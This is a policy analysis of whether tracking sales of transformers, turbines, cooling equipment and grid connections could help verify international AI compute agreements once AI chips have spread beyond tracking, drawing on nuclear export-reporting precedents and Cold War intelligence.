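# Power transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and grid connections as a means of verifying AI agreements

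## Why AI verification relies on chips, and what else a data center needs

An international AI agreement is a set of promises between states about how they will build or use artificial intelligence, and verification means checking that the other parties keep them. Researchers have drafted several such agreements in recent years, and nearly all rely for verification on AI chips (also called accelerators), the specialized processors that train and run large models. To use these chips, a data center also needs transformers, switchgear, cooling machinery and either a grid connection or its own power plant, and buyers currently wait years for some of these. If chips spread too widely to track, this other equipment might still reveal an undeclared facility, one that a party should have reported but did not. A verification hook is a point in the supply or use of an input where an outsider can learn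 that someone is building or running an AI facility.

### What an agreement would limit

Most draft agreements limit computing power, or "compute". Some limit the total arithmetic used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others limit the speed of a group of linked chips, measured in operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The two loosest would allow training runs a thousand times larger, up to 10^27 FLOP, and add speed caps of 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second at eight-bit precision, so those caps equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s, or twice as many at sixteen-bit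 precision.

An agreement could cover more than compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists the location of AI systems, the data that developers train on, developers' adherence to declared protocols and the industries that use the resulting systems. Of the items on the list, compute is the one that outsiders can come closest to counting.

Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations inside monitored facilities, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding existing hidden capacity. Of the eight proposals compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include monitoring of power consumption. The comparison has no category for sales of power or cooling equipment.

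### Why the proposals start from chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They name four properties of compute that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips in a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A handful of firms dominate the supply chain, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips. The UN board's scientists add that compute is necessary, noting that the amount used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade.

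The first of these properties depends largely on the equipment around the chips. A single chip fits in a hand, but according to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster is conspicuous because of its electricity demand, its cooling plant and the permits for both. They also suggest using this infrastructure to estimate how much compute an actor has. Part of the standard argument for governing chips therefore already depends on power equipment.

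The fourth property matters most in practice. Under the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient today, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a controlled facility, states would by default refuse any transfer outside the scheme, and any factory that inspectors could not track would stop production. This is feasible while each critical step has only one or a few suppliers. Such a step is a chokepoint because monitoring or restricting those suppliers affects nearly every buyer.

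### How chip diffusion could end this

Chip diffusion is the spread of capable AI chips to so many makers and owners that tracking them no longer covers most computing power. It could happen if more countries develop their own chip industries, if smuggling spreads chips more widely, or if a dangerous model comes to need less compute, so that more owners have enough for one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the window for chip-based control is narrowing. In its view, chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated, because China is spending heavily to change that. The tools that would be most useful for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chip, do not exist yet. The paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026,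 that would be between late 2031 and 2034. By then, the firms and governments that had the leverage to impose the meters on everyone may have lost it.

Three months later, Koopmanschap and Barten judged that the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. A covert factory could not make frontier chips today, because the process is too complex and the plant too large to hide. They expect chip tracking to keep working even if the legal limit on compute is lowered, and they see finding small hidden facilities as the weak point.

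These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "the coming years" is an unspecified period and Ansari is worried about the early 2030s. The evidence from China supports both positions.

For now, Chinese output is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's best current chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. Huawei's projected 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

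Memory is the main constraint on Chinese AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. As of 25 November 2026, no Chinese company was making it in volume, according to Downing (2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use domestic high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

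Manufacturing capacity is harder to judge. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the limited advanced capacity at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as a more immediate constraint than design skill. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast that SMIC would stop being Huawei's bottleneck. It conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, of which Huawei's chips would need at most 20,000. Both could be right if Huawei gets its wafers and the smaller designers have to wait for the rest.

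China's chip industry is growing. SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-owned Global Times. In the same newspaper, Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reported that the memory maker CXMT's revenue was about seven times what it had been a year earlier, though higher memory prices explain some of the increase. Huawei plans two more AI chips for 2027 and has shipped more than 1,000 multi-chip systems to over 370 unnamed customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

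For a verifier, the number of chips a country can make is probably a better measure than its market share. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are a small fraction of world supply, but they would fill 88 clusters of 10,000. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but its output would be more than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. A state with a second supply chain of that size would have to open it to inspectors voluntarily, because there would be no foreign supplier that could be told to stop selling.

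Smuggling already affects the supply of chip parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips, a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Finished chips are also hard to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which would still be a large number at the start of a treaty.

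### From the grid to the chip, and out again as heat

Large data centers usually get their electricity from the transmission grid, which carries power at very high voltage to reduce energy losses over long distances. A large power transformer at the edge of the site lowers the voltage to a level the site's cables can carry. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study of data center economics for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

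The alternative to a grid connection is behind-the-meter generation, where the operator produces power on site, on its own side of the utility meter. This usually means gas turbines, in which burning gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. The AI company xAI runs its Colossus facility in Tennessee with roughly 460 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines. A site with enough turbines can do without the grid, though it may still need transformers to match the generators' voltage to its own.

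From there the current passes through switchgear, which consists of breakers, switches and protective devices that route electricity around the site and cut off a section when a fault occurs. Smaller transformers lower the voltage again, to a few hundred volts. If the power fails, backup batteries take over within a fraction of a second and carry the load until diesel generators start. A training run can restart from its last saved state, so a site that only trains models can operate with less backup than one that serves customers. Finally, power supplies in each rack convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators next to the chip reduce the voltage to around one volt.

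Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove as fast as it is produced. In a liquid-cooled facility, coolant flows through a metal plate on top of each chip. A coolant distribution unit pumps this liquid to the racks and transfers its heat, through a heat exchanger, to the building's water loop. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools that water and moves the heat into another water circuit. That circuit runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the air.

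Not every site has the whole cooling chain. Some chillers use fans to blow their heat straight into the air, so they need no tower. In cold weather, an operator can also bypass the chiller. Koopmanschap and Barten say that towers and large water-cooled plants start to become economical at 5 to 10 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

Because each chip needs a fairly predictable amount of power, the electrical capacity of a site puts a limit on how many chips it can run:

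number of chips = facility power / (PUE × power per chip, including its share of the server)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, for every watt the computing equipment uses, another 0.2 watts goes to cooling, lighting and conversion losses.

At a PUE of 1.2, a 100 MW facility full of H100s has 83.3 MW for computing. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kW per chip, so the facility can support about 64,000 chips. Including storage and the network between servers, which the 1.3 kW leaves out, would lower the count, while servers running below their rated power would raise it. Changing the assumed PUE affects the count only moderately, giving 70,000 chips at 1.1 and 51,000 at 1.5.

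Koopmanschap and Barten use a common rule of thumb that equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, which somewhat understates the power needed. By the same calculation as above, at 1.3 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, 10,000 H100s need 15.6 MW, and a 10 MW site holds about 6,400.

Newer chips change the result much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 MW, or at least 2 kW each. At that rate the 100 MW facility holds at most 42,000 chips, a third fewer than before, but each one does far more computation. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's 2026 output imply an average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip. The table shows the result if the average 2026 chip draws 2 kW or 3 kW, a range assumed for illustration.

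| Chip | Power per chip, with server share | Chips in 100 MW at PUE 1.2 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 kW | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Average Nvidia chip of 2026, low power | 2 kW | 42,000 | 162,000 |
| Average Nvidia chip of 2026, high power | 3 kW | 28,000 | 108,000 |

So the same building, with the same transformers and chillers, could hold roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the compute. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the preceding Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. The real gain may well be smaller, because vendors choose flattering workloads for such claims. Still, an operator can multiply a site's compute by replacing old chips with new ones, without ordering a transformer or asking the utility for more power. An inspector who knows only the site's power capacity has to assume it uses the newest chips available,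 which gives only an upper limit on compute. Power capacity doesn't prove that the site holds any AI chips.

The formula also doesn't imply that electricity is the limiting factor in any given country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. Tracking the equipment there would not limit how many chips China could run, so the only reason to do it would be the information it provides.

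### Purchase, connection and operation

Verification could take place when someone buys equipment, when a site connects to its power supply, or once the site is running. A verifier would get different information and a different amount of warning at each stage.

Developers often order power equipment years before the chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a large transformer in North America takes more than two years on average to arrive after it is ordered, and can take five. For turbines of about 50 MW and up, the wait has grown to two or three years or more. Chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so a transformer order can point to a future facility well before any chip shipment does. The order shows the buyer and a rating in megawatts, but not what the electricity is for, and it may not show the site. OpenAI energized the first 147 MW at Abilene in thirteen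 months, about half the average wait for a large transformer, which suggests that fast-moving developers secure equipment before they need it or find a quicker substitute.

A developer seeking a grid connection asks a utility or grid operator for a certain number of megawatts at a certain address. The request joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for study and approval. In the United Kingdom, the wait is roughly three years in Scotland and can be five or more elsewhere. A site that relies entirely on its own turbines never joins the queue, but verifiers could look for its turbine purchase and fuel supply instead.

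Operation is the only one of the three moments that also covers facilities built before an agreement. A running site draws power through a meter and gives off heat. States can look for the heat and the cooling plant with satellites and other national technical means, which are intelligence tools that need no cooperation from the observed country. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready now for coarse detection. Power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of its false alarm rate.

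By the time a meter shows a data center's load, it may be too late to prevent a prohibited training run. If the 64,000 H100s from the worked example ran at 40% of their sixteen-bit peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would pass the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, in about eleven hours. They would need about fifteen months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

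## The case for tracking power and cooling equipment

Tracking power and cooling equipment would mean recording who buys it and where it goes, then comparing that with the AI facilities each state has declared. The case for doing this has four premises, some stronger than others.

### Four premises

The first premise, that every large AI site needs this equipment whoever made its chips, is hard to dispute. Smuggled Nvidia chips, Huawei chips and chips from some future factory all turn electricity into heat. A state that escaped chip tracking by making its own chips would still have to supply tens of megawatts to a building and remove the heat. It might need more transformers and chillers than its rivals, since chips made with older processes generally use more electricity for the same computation.

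The second premise is that the equipment is bulky and expensive, and buyers order it long before they need it. A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes and cost millions of dollars. It usually travels on a special railcar or a slow multi-axle trailer that needs road permits, whereas a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase. The premise fits transformers and big turbines best. Chillers and coolant distribution units are smaller and often standard products that arrive on ordinary trucks.

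Third, the makers already keep records for their own reasons. A transformer maker needs the voltages, the rating and the site conditions to design a unit. It then tests the unit, gives it a serial number, ships it to an address and often sends engineers to install it. Turbine makers usually service their machines for years afterwards. A verifier would therefore need copies of existing paperwork rather than new technology. However, a government could order its own manufacturers to keep a second, false set of records, and China makes most of this equipment at home.

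The last premise is that equipment tracking provides evidence independent of chip tracking. Suppose chip tracking would miss a given hidden facility 20% of the time, and equipment tracking would miss it 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, both miss it only 10% of the time. If every facility that evades chip tracking also evades equipment tracking, both miss it 20% of the time, and equipment tracking adds nothing. The real figure is probably between the two. Chips and transformers come from different industries with different staff and shippers, which makes independent failures more likely. But a government that controls both industries could falsify both sets of records at once.

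Together, the premises support the conclusion that an agency with access to enough accurate records could notice a large facility under construction before it starts running, but they don't establish that the facility is for AI.

### What researchers have proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct proposal, in two sentences of a long paper. It suggests that public statements and privately disclosed documents from data center suppliers could help reveal hidden AI data centers, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. It does not say which suppliers would report or what they would report.

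Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, sensors attached to chips, and whistleblower programs. Each layer could, if fully developed, verify an agreement on its own. They place supplier information outside these six, in a group of 15 supplementary mechanisms that each either cover too little or have a clear way around them. They think using supplier information would take little research and would be valuable only as a supplement. They build the main system on chips partly because electricity has so many other uses.

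The same paper makes another point that supports collecting supplier information better than its own argument for doing so. Dodging one check can expose a violator to another. For example, a state might put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but it would probably have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and someone there might reveal it. The paper also lists staff at suppliers of chips, energy and other data center equipment among the people who would know about a hidden facility. A violator who relies on false paperwork from a transformer factory is more likely to be caught if the engineers who tested and installed the transformer can speak privately to inspectors.

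Earlier work concentrated on electricity use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, included energy monitoring among ten methods. A state could get grid data through espionage, or the parties could agree to install measuring devices. An analyst would then estimate a site's computation from its energy use and judge whether the site exceeded its limit. As a precedent, they cited economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They expected coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and noted that a state could disguise a data center's power use or put the data center inside a power plant.

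Wasil and colleagues also proposed analyzing customs data for unusual movements of "critical hardware, equipment or raw materials". That wording could cover transformers and chillers, although their only named example is high-performance chips. They list two ways to evade the checks, making chips locally and using older ones, but neither would hide an imported transformer. A state that also made its transformers locally would evade customs checks on both chips and transformers.

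*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) discusses using grid information to check whether a state's list of data centers is complete. According to the paper, even coarse data could help, because a large electrical load that no declared site explains suggests an omission. But a map of a country's major loads would also be useful to anyone planning to attack the country.

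They sketch a way around this, in which the inspected state would enter its grid data into a secure computer system, the inspecting state would enter its own intelligence estimates, and the system would report only whether the two agreed. Harack and colleagues warn that the inspecting state could craft its entries to learn more than the agreement was meant to reveal, and that the inspected state could learn how good the other's intelligence is. A register of equipment deliveries would also reveal sensitive information, because it would show where military bases and weapons plants get their power.

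The draft treaty with the strictest compute limits, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would also use power monitoring to locate existing chips and bring them into monitored facilities. It would combine this with supply chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. For new chips, it relies on the concentration of the chip supply chain.

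None of these papers proposes equipment tracking as a full replacement for chip tracking. The claim that it could substitute for chip tracking after chips have spread is an extension of their reasoning, and they do not defend it.

### How a reporting scheme could work

They also do not explain how a register of equipment would work. The scheme described here is a reconstruction. Its reporting rules come from nuclear export controls, and its responses to suspected violations come from Baker and colleagues.

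The parties would first agree on a list of equipment and a threshold size for each item, perhaps 10 MW of capacity. The threshold would have to apply to a buyer's total purchases over a period, or the buyer could split one large order into many small ones. A threshold this high could not enforce the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored clusters, because 16 H100s need only about 25 kW.

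Makers would then report each order above the threshold, with the buyer, rating, serial number, expected delivery date and destination. Reports at the time of order would give the most warning. A second report on delivery would reveal cancellations and changes of address.

The buyer would separately declare what the equipment is for. A data center developer would name the site and give its planned power and opening date, while a steelmaker would name the mill. Resellers would have to pass this obligation on to the final user, who could otherwise easily hide by buying through them.

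An agency would match the deliveries to the declared sites. It could first compare the equipment at each site with the site's declared size. For example, a data center declared at 40 MW with a PUE of 1.2 has about 33 MW of computing equipment, so its cooling has to remove about 33 MW of heat. Operators often install spare units, and a cautious one might buy a complete duplicate set. The deliveries in the table are invented for illustration.

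| Equipment | Delivered | Needed for 40 MW | Needed with a full duplicate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 120 MW | 40 MW | 80 MW |
| Chillers | 100 MW of heat | 33 MW of heat | 67 MW of heat |
| Coolant distribution units | 80 MW of heat | 33 MW of heat | 67 MW of heat |

Every delivery exceeds what even a cautious buyer would need by 20% to 50%. The owner may be planning a second phase or sending the surplus to an undeclared site. The comparison is more useful because the reports come from three different manufacturers, who would all have to misreport consistently to hide the excess.

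The agency could also draw up a balance for the whole country:

unexplained capacity = production + imports − exports − capacity at confirmed sites − spares in storage − scrapped units

This resembles the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium and plutonium, but the opening stock would be much harder to establish. Transformers commonly last for decades, so most of those in service at the start of a treaty would predate the register. A state could take the transformers from a closed aluminum smelter and use them to power a hidden data center without placing an order. Inspectors would have to either inventory old equipment or accept that the balance covers only new construction.

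Baker and colleagues give a sequence of responses to ambiguous evidence such as a mismatch, starting with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation of the suspicious site or company. If doubt remained, the parties could allow more intrusive checks, demand a temporary shutdown of computing clusters or impose a partial penalty. The partial penalty is meant to deter a state from splitting one serious violation into several ambiguous ones, as a careful buyer of transformers would. The agency would need enough inspectors to follow up on mismatches, and false alarms could take up most of their time.

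### Nuclear export reporting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, has run a scheme of this kind for more than two decades. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a state's basic inspection agreement, to help the agency find undeclared nuclear activities. The model protocol has two technical annexes.

States report their exports of the equipment and materials listed in Annex II of the IAEA Additional Protocol every quarter, and their imports when the IAEA asks (Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). The protocol text for Austria and other EU countries, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires an export report to give the item's identity, the quantity and the place where the recipient intends to use it. In the United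 States, exporters file the reports themselves by the 15th of January, April, July and October, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting requirements*.

The IAEA uses these reports to test whether a state's declarations are consistent and complete. If a supplier reports sending reactor parts to a place where the receiving state has declared no reactor, inspectors can ask about that specific shipment. *States’ reporting of Annex II exports (AP)*, a paper for the European Commission's research center, says other export licensing records could also help if states volunteered them.

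Participation in the scheme has been good. The protocol was in force in 129 countries by May 2017, according to *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017). But about a quarter of the states with comprehensive inspection agreements have stayed out, including a couple with substantial nuclear industries. It is hard for outsiders to judge how many hidden activities the reports have exposed, because the IAEA keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential.

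The Annex II list also still reflects the technology of 1997 (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP 2023). A list for data centers would go out of date faster. Liquid cooling was a niche product a few years ago, so a list drafted then could easily have left out coolant distribution units.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, *Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol* lists equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so an unexplained delivery is suspicious in itself, whereas a transformer could be going to a data center, a steel mill or a suburb. Second, Annex II covers trade between countries, so a similar rule for AI would not cover a transformer that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese developer.

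Annex I is a better model for domestic production. It requires a state to declare the scale of operations at each location that carries out certain activities. Its drafters chose those activities to cover chokepoints in the production of nuclear fuel, according to VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022). The IAEA has specific authority to visit these locations. An equivalent rule for AI would require a state to declare the output of each large transformer or turbine factory, and would give inspectors the right to examine the factory and its order book.

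After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had equipped its secret uranium enrichment program partly with industrial goods that the nuclear export lists did not cover. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, adopted a list of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as machine tools, high-strength steel and vacuum equipment. Member governments license exports of these items and tell one another when they refuse a sale.

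The dual-use list made buying harder but did not stop it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that had centrifuge parts made for Libya in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Western governments intercepted a shipment of these parts in 2003, mainly because of intelligence work inside the network and to a lesser extent because of export records.

The list also shows how a good technical threshold can leave out most of the ordinary trade. It includes frequency changers, a kind of power supply, but only those that can run at 600 hertz or more. Centrifuge motors need such frequencies, but most factory motors do not. A data center's main transformer has no such distinguishing specification. It runs at 50 or 60 hertz, like every other transformer on the grid.

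The procurement channel in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closest to an end-use declaration. Before allowing a sale to Iran of goods on either of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, a government had to submit a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the deal's parties reviewed the item, the buyer and the intended use. Iran agreed to let the IAEA check how specialized nuclear items were used and to let the exporting government do the same for dual-use items.

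The channel handled only a few dozen proposals in its first years, so it was never tested on a large volume of trade. The United States left the deal in 2018, which drove many foreign companies out of Iran, and the channel ended when earlier UN sanctions returned in September 2025. The channel applied to one country, which bought from foreign suppliers and had accepted the checks in return for sanctions relief. An AI agreement would have to handle thousands of orders a year, and the most important parties would buy mostly from domestic factories.

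### How the CIA measured a secret plant's power supply

A state can also learn about power equipment when nobody reports anything. In August 1958, Charles Reeves of the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division showed his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It was of the control room of the Urals power system, with a wall diagram of power plants, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt writes in *The Decryption of a Picture* that he badgered Reeves into trying to read the diagram and that Reeves did the analysis, though Lowenhaupt sometimes gets the credit for it.

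The CIA wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making. An enrichment plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so estimating the plant's power supply would be a step toward estimating its output.

Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric plant, recognizing the way its transmission lines connected from a Soviet trade journal. Published descriptions of those lines led him to a substation near Sverdlovsk and from there to other power plants. He checked his reading of the diagram's symbols against observations from a British delegation's visit in 1957. The delegation had counted eight generators at one plant and five at another, which matched the diagram.

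One line was missing, a 220-kilovolt line from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk that Soviet publications had mentioned. An anniversary book gave its length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. He eventually worked out that ten high-voltage lines supplied the complex. From those lines and the generating stations behind them, he estimated in April 1959 that the plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. That July, photographs from a U-2 spy plane showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

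This is good evidence that outsiders can measure the power supply of a very large site in a country that keeps its grid secret. Reeves needed about five months and more than 140 sources, including press articles, reports from returning prisoners of war and photographs from balloons. Analysts today have far better satellite images and software that helps them read documents.

It is much weaker evidence that they could find a hidden data center. Reeves was estimating the power use of known or suspected atomic sites, so he did not have to discover them. The enrichment plant was also very large for its region. CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later survey from satellite photographs, put the capacity available there at about 6,500 MW, and the plant's supply equaled roughly 15% of that. The margin of error for the plant was 150 MW in either direction, which is more than a 100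 MW data center would use.

Estimating a plant's output from its power use requires knowing how efficiently it uses that power. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into Soviet enrichment plants but was very unsure how efficiently the plants used it. The Soviet Union had started to replace the old process, gaseous diffusion, with centrifuges, which need far less electricity. A pilot centrifuge plant opened in 1957 and a full industrial plant was running by 1964, yet a US intelligence estimate that year judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. Similarly, if a data center upgraded to more efficient chips without inspectors knowing, they would underestimate its computing capacity from its power use.

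In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet nuclear project, warned that cooling towers could reveal the first plutonium complex because their steam would be visible, especially in winter. He urged the government to move the site to a lake, whose water could cool the plant without towers, and it did. Wasil and colleagues list pumping heat into a large body of water as one way to hide a data center.

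By 1965, according to Bukharin, the United States had correctly identified every Soviet center for producing bomb material. The sites it seems to have missed were less conspicuous, such as factories for non-nuclear warhead parts and research institutes in Moscow and other large cities. A data center in an ordinary industrial district, with a power supply similar to its neighbors', would be more like these missed sites than like the production centers.

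## The case for tracking chips first

If inspectors can find the chips, they have little need to trace the transformers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three reasons to track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers: a dangerous site may be too small to find, chips are closer to the activity that a treaty limits, and few factories can make them. Their appendix "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers" discusses power and cooling mainly as clues to a building's location, so applying it to equipment sales takes some interpretation. Scher and Thiergart also assume that the chip supply chain is still narrow. If chips have already spread, some of their reasons hold up better than others.

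### Hidden sites may be too small to find

Chips that train a model together are normally close to each other because they constantly exchange results. Distributed training lets separate sites share one training run, often by exchanging results less frequently. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, linked by its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that needs 100,000 H100s and spreads them over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to break a treaty could afford it.

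They calculate that each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is roughly the rated power of the servers alone, and cooling at a PUE of 1.2 would raise the total to nearly 8 MW. They doubt that such a load would reveal a secret data center. The state might not need a new building, since by an estimate they cite, about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW. They add that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They also don't expect cooling equipment to help much, because some powerful chips can run on air cooling and a state could probably disguise the difference.

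Whether a violator has to split its chips across sites depends on the treaty's compute limit. A site with 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would pass 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed ceiling, in about six days. It would need almost sixteen years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but 20 such sites together would need less than ten months. One small site is therefore enough to break a strict limit, and distributed training matters mainly under looser ones.

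As chips become more efficient, hidden sites need less power and are harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so a cluster that needed 8 MW in 2024 would need about 3 MW two years later for the same computation. But a state with its own chip industry may not have the best chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW for computing. At that ratio, 5,000 H100-equivalents need 10.5 MW before cooling, compared with about 6.4 MW for actual H100s. If chips spread to more countries, hidden sites would therefore be easier to spot when those countries make their own mediocre chips than when they smuggle in the newest Nvidia models.

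Splitting a cluster also hides the individual sites better than it hides the purchases, because the 20 sites would still need about 150 MW of transformers and cooling in total. A register that added up each buyer's orders could reveal this, although 20 front companies ordering 8 MW each might all stay below a 10 MW reporting threshold.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Chip tracking is meant to keep chips from reaching such sites, so that inspectors don't have to find them. This fails once a state can make or buy chips that no inspector has recorded. Small sites are then a problem for chip tracking as well as equipment tracking, so they are no longer a reason to prefer tracking chips.

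### Chips are closer to what a treaty limits

A treaty could require states to declare every data center above, say, 5 MW. Scher and Thiergart object that the list would include hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which handle classified government networks. Any inspectors a state admitted would be looking for AI chips anyway. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that non-AI work used more than 80% of data center power, so most inspections would find nothing relevant. Equipment records would cover even more irrelevant sites, because steel mills and hospitals also buy transformers and chillers.

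The 80% figure is out of date. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts the following worldwide electricity use, in terawatt-hours:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| All data centers | 447 | 565 | 702 |
| AI share of server electricity | 33% | 47% | 56% |

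AI servers account for 31% of the 2026 total, but that figure excludes the electricity used to cool them. If cooling is divided in proportion to server use, about 53% of data center electricity in 2026 goes to work other than AI. The United States will probably shift further toward AI. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, project that AI servers will use 55% of the country's data center electricity in 2030, and 84% of the electricity that goes to servers. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, found slower growth in AI electricity use than Gartner did, but it counts whole AI-focused data centers instead of servers. Electricity use at those data centers rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers.

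The shift helps equipment tracking more than these shares suggest, because a register of new orders would mostly record new construction. Gartner expects AI servers to use 80 terawatt-hours more in 2026 than in 2025, and conventional servers only 2 more. A new data center is therefore much more likely to be for AI than an existing one is. However, these net figures leave out new conventional sites that replace old ones, and the owners of those new sites also order transformers. If a treaty permits some AI, an inspector who finds an AI data center also still has to learn what it does.

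Counting chips doesn't answer that question either, since the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Electricity use may be better evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a power meter at a data center could usually detect large training runs, because training makes the load rise and fall about once a second. An operator could hide the pattern only at considerable cost. However, the method needs a meter at a site the inspectors already know about, other loads with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and nobody has yet shown that it works on measurements from a real multi-chip facility.

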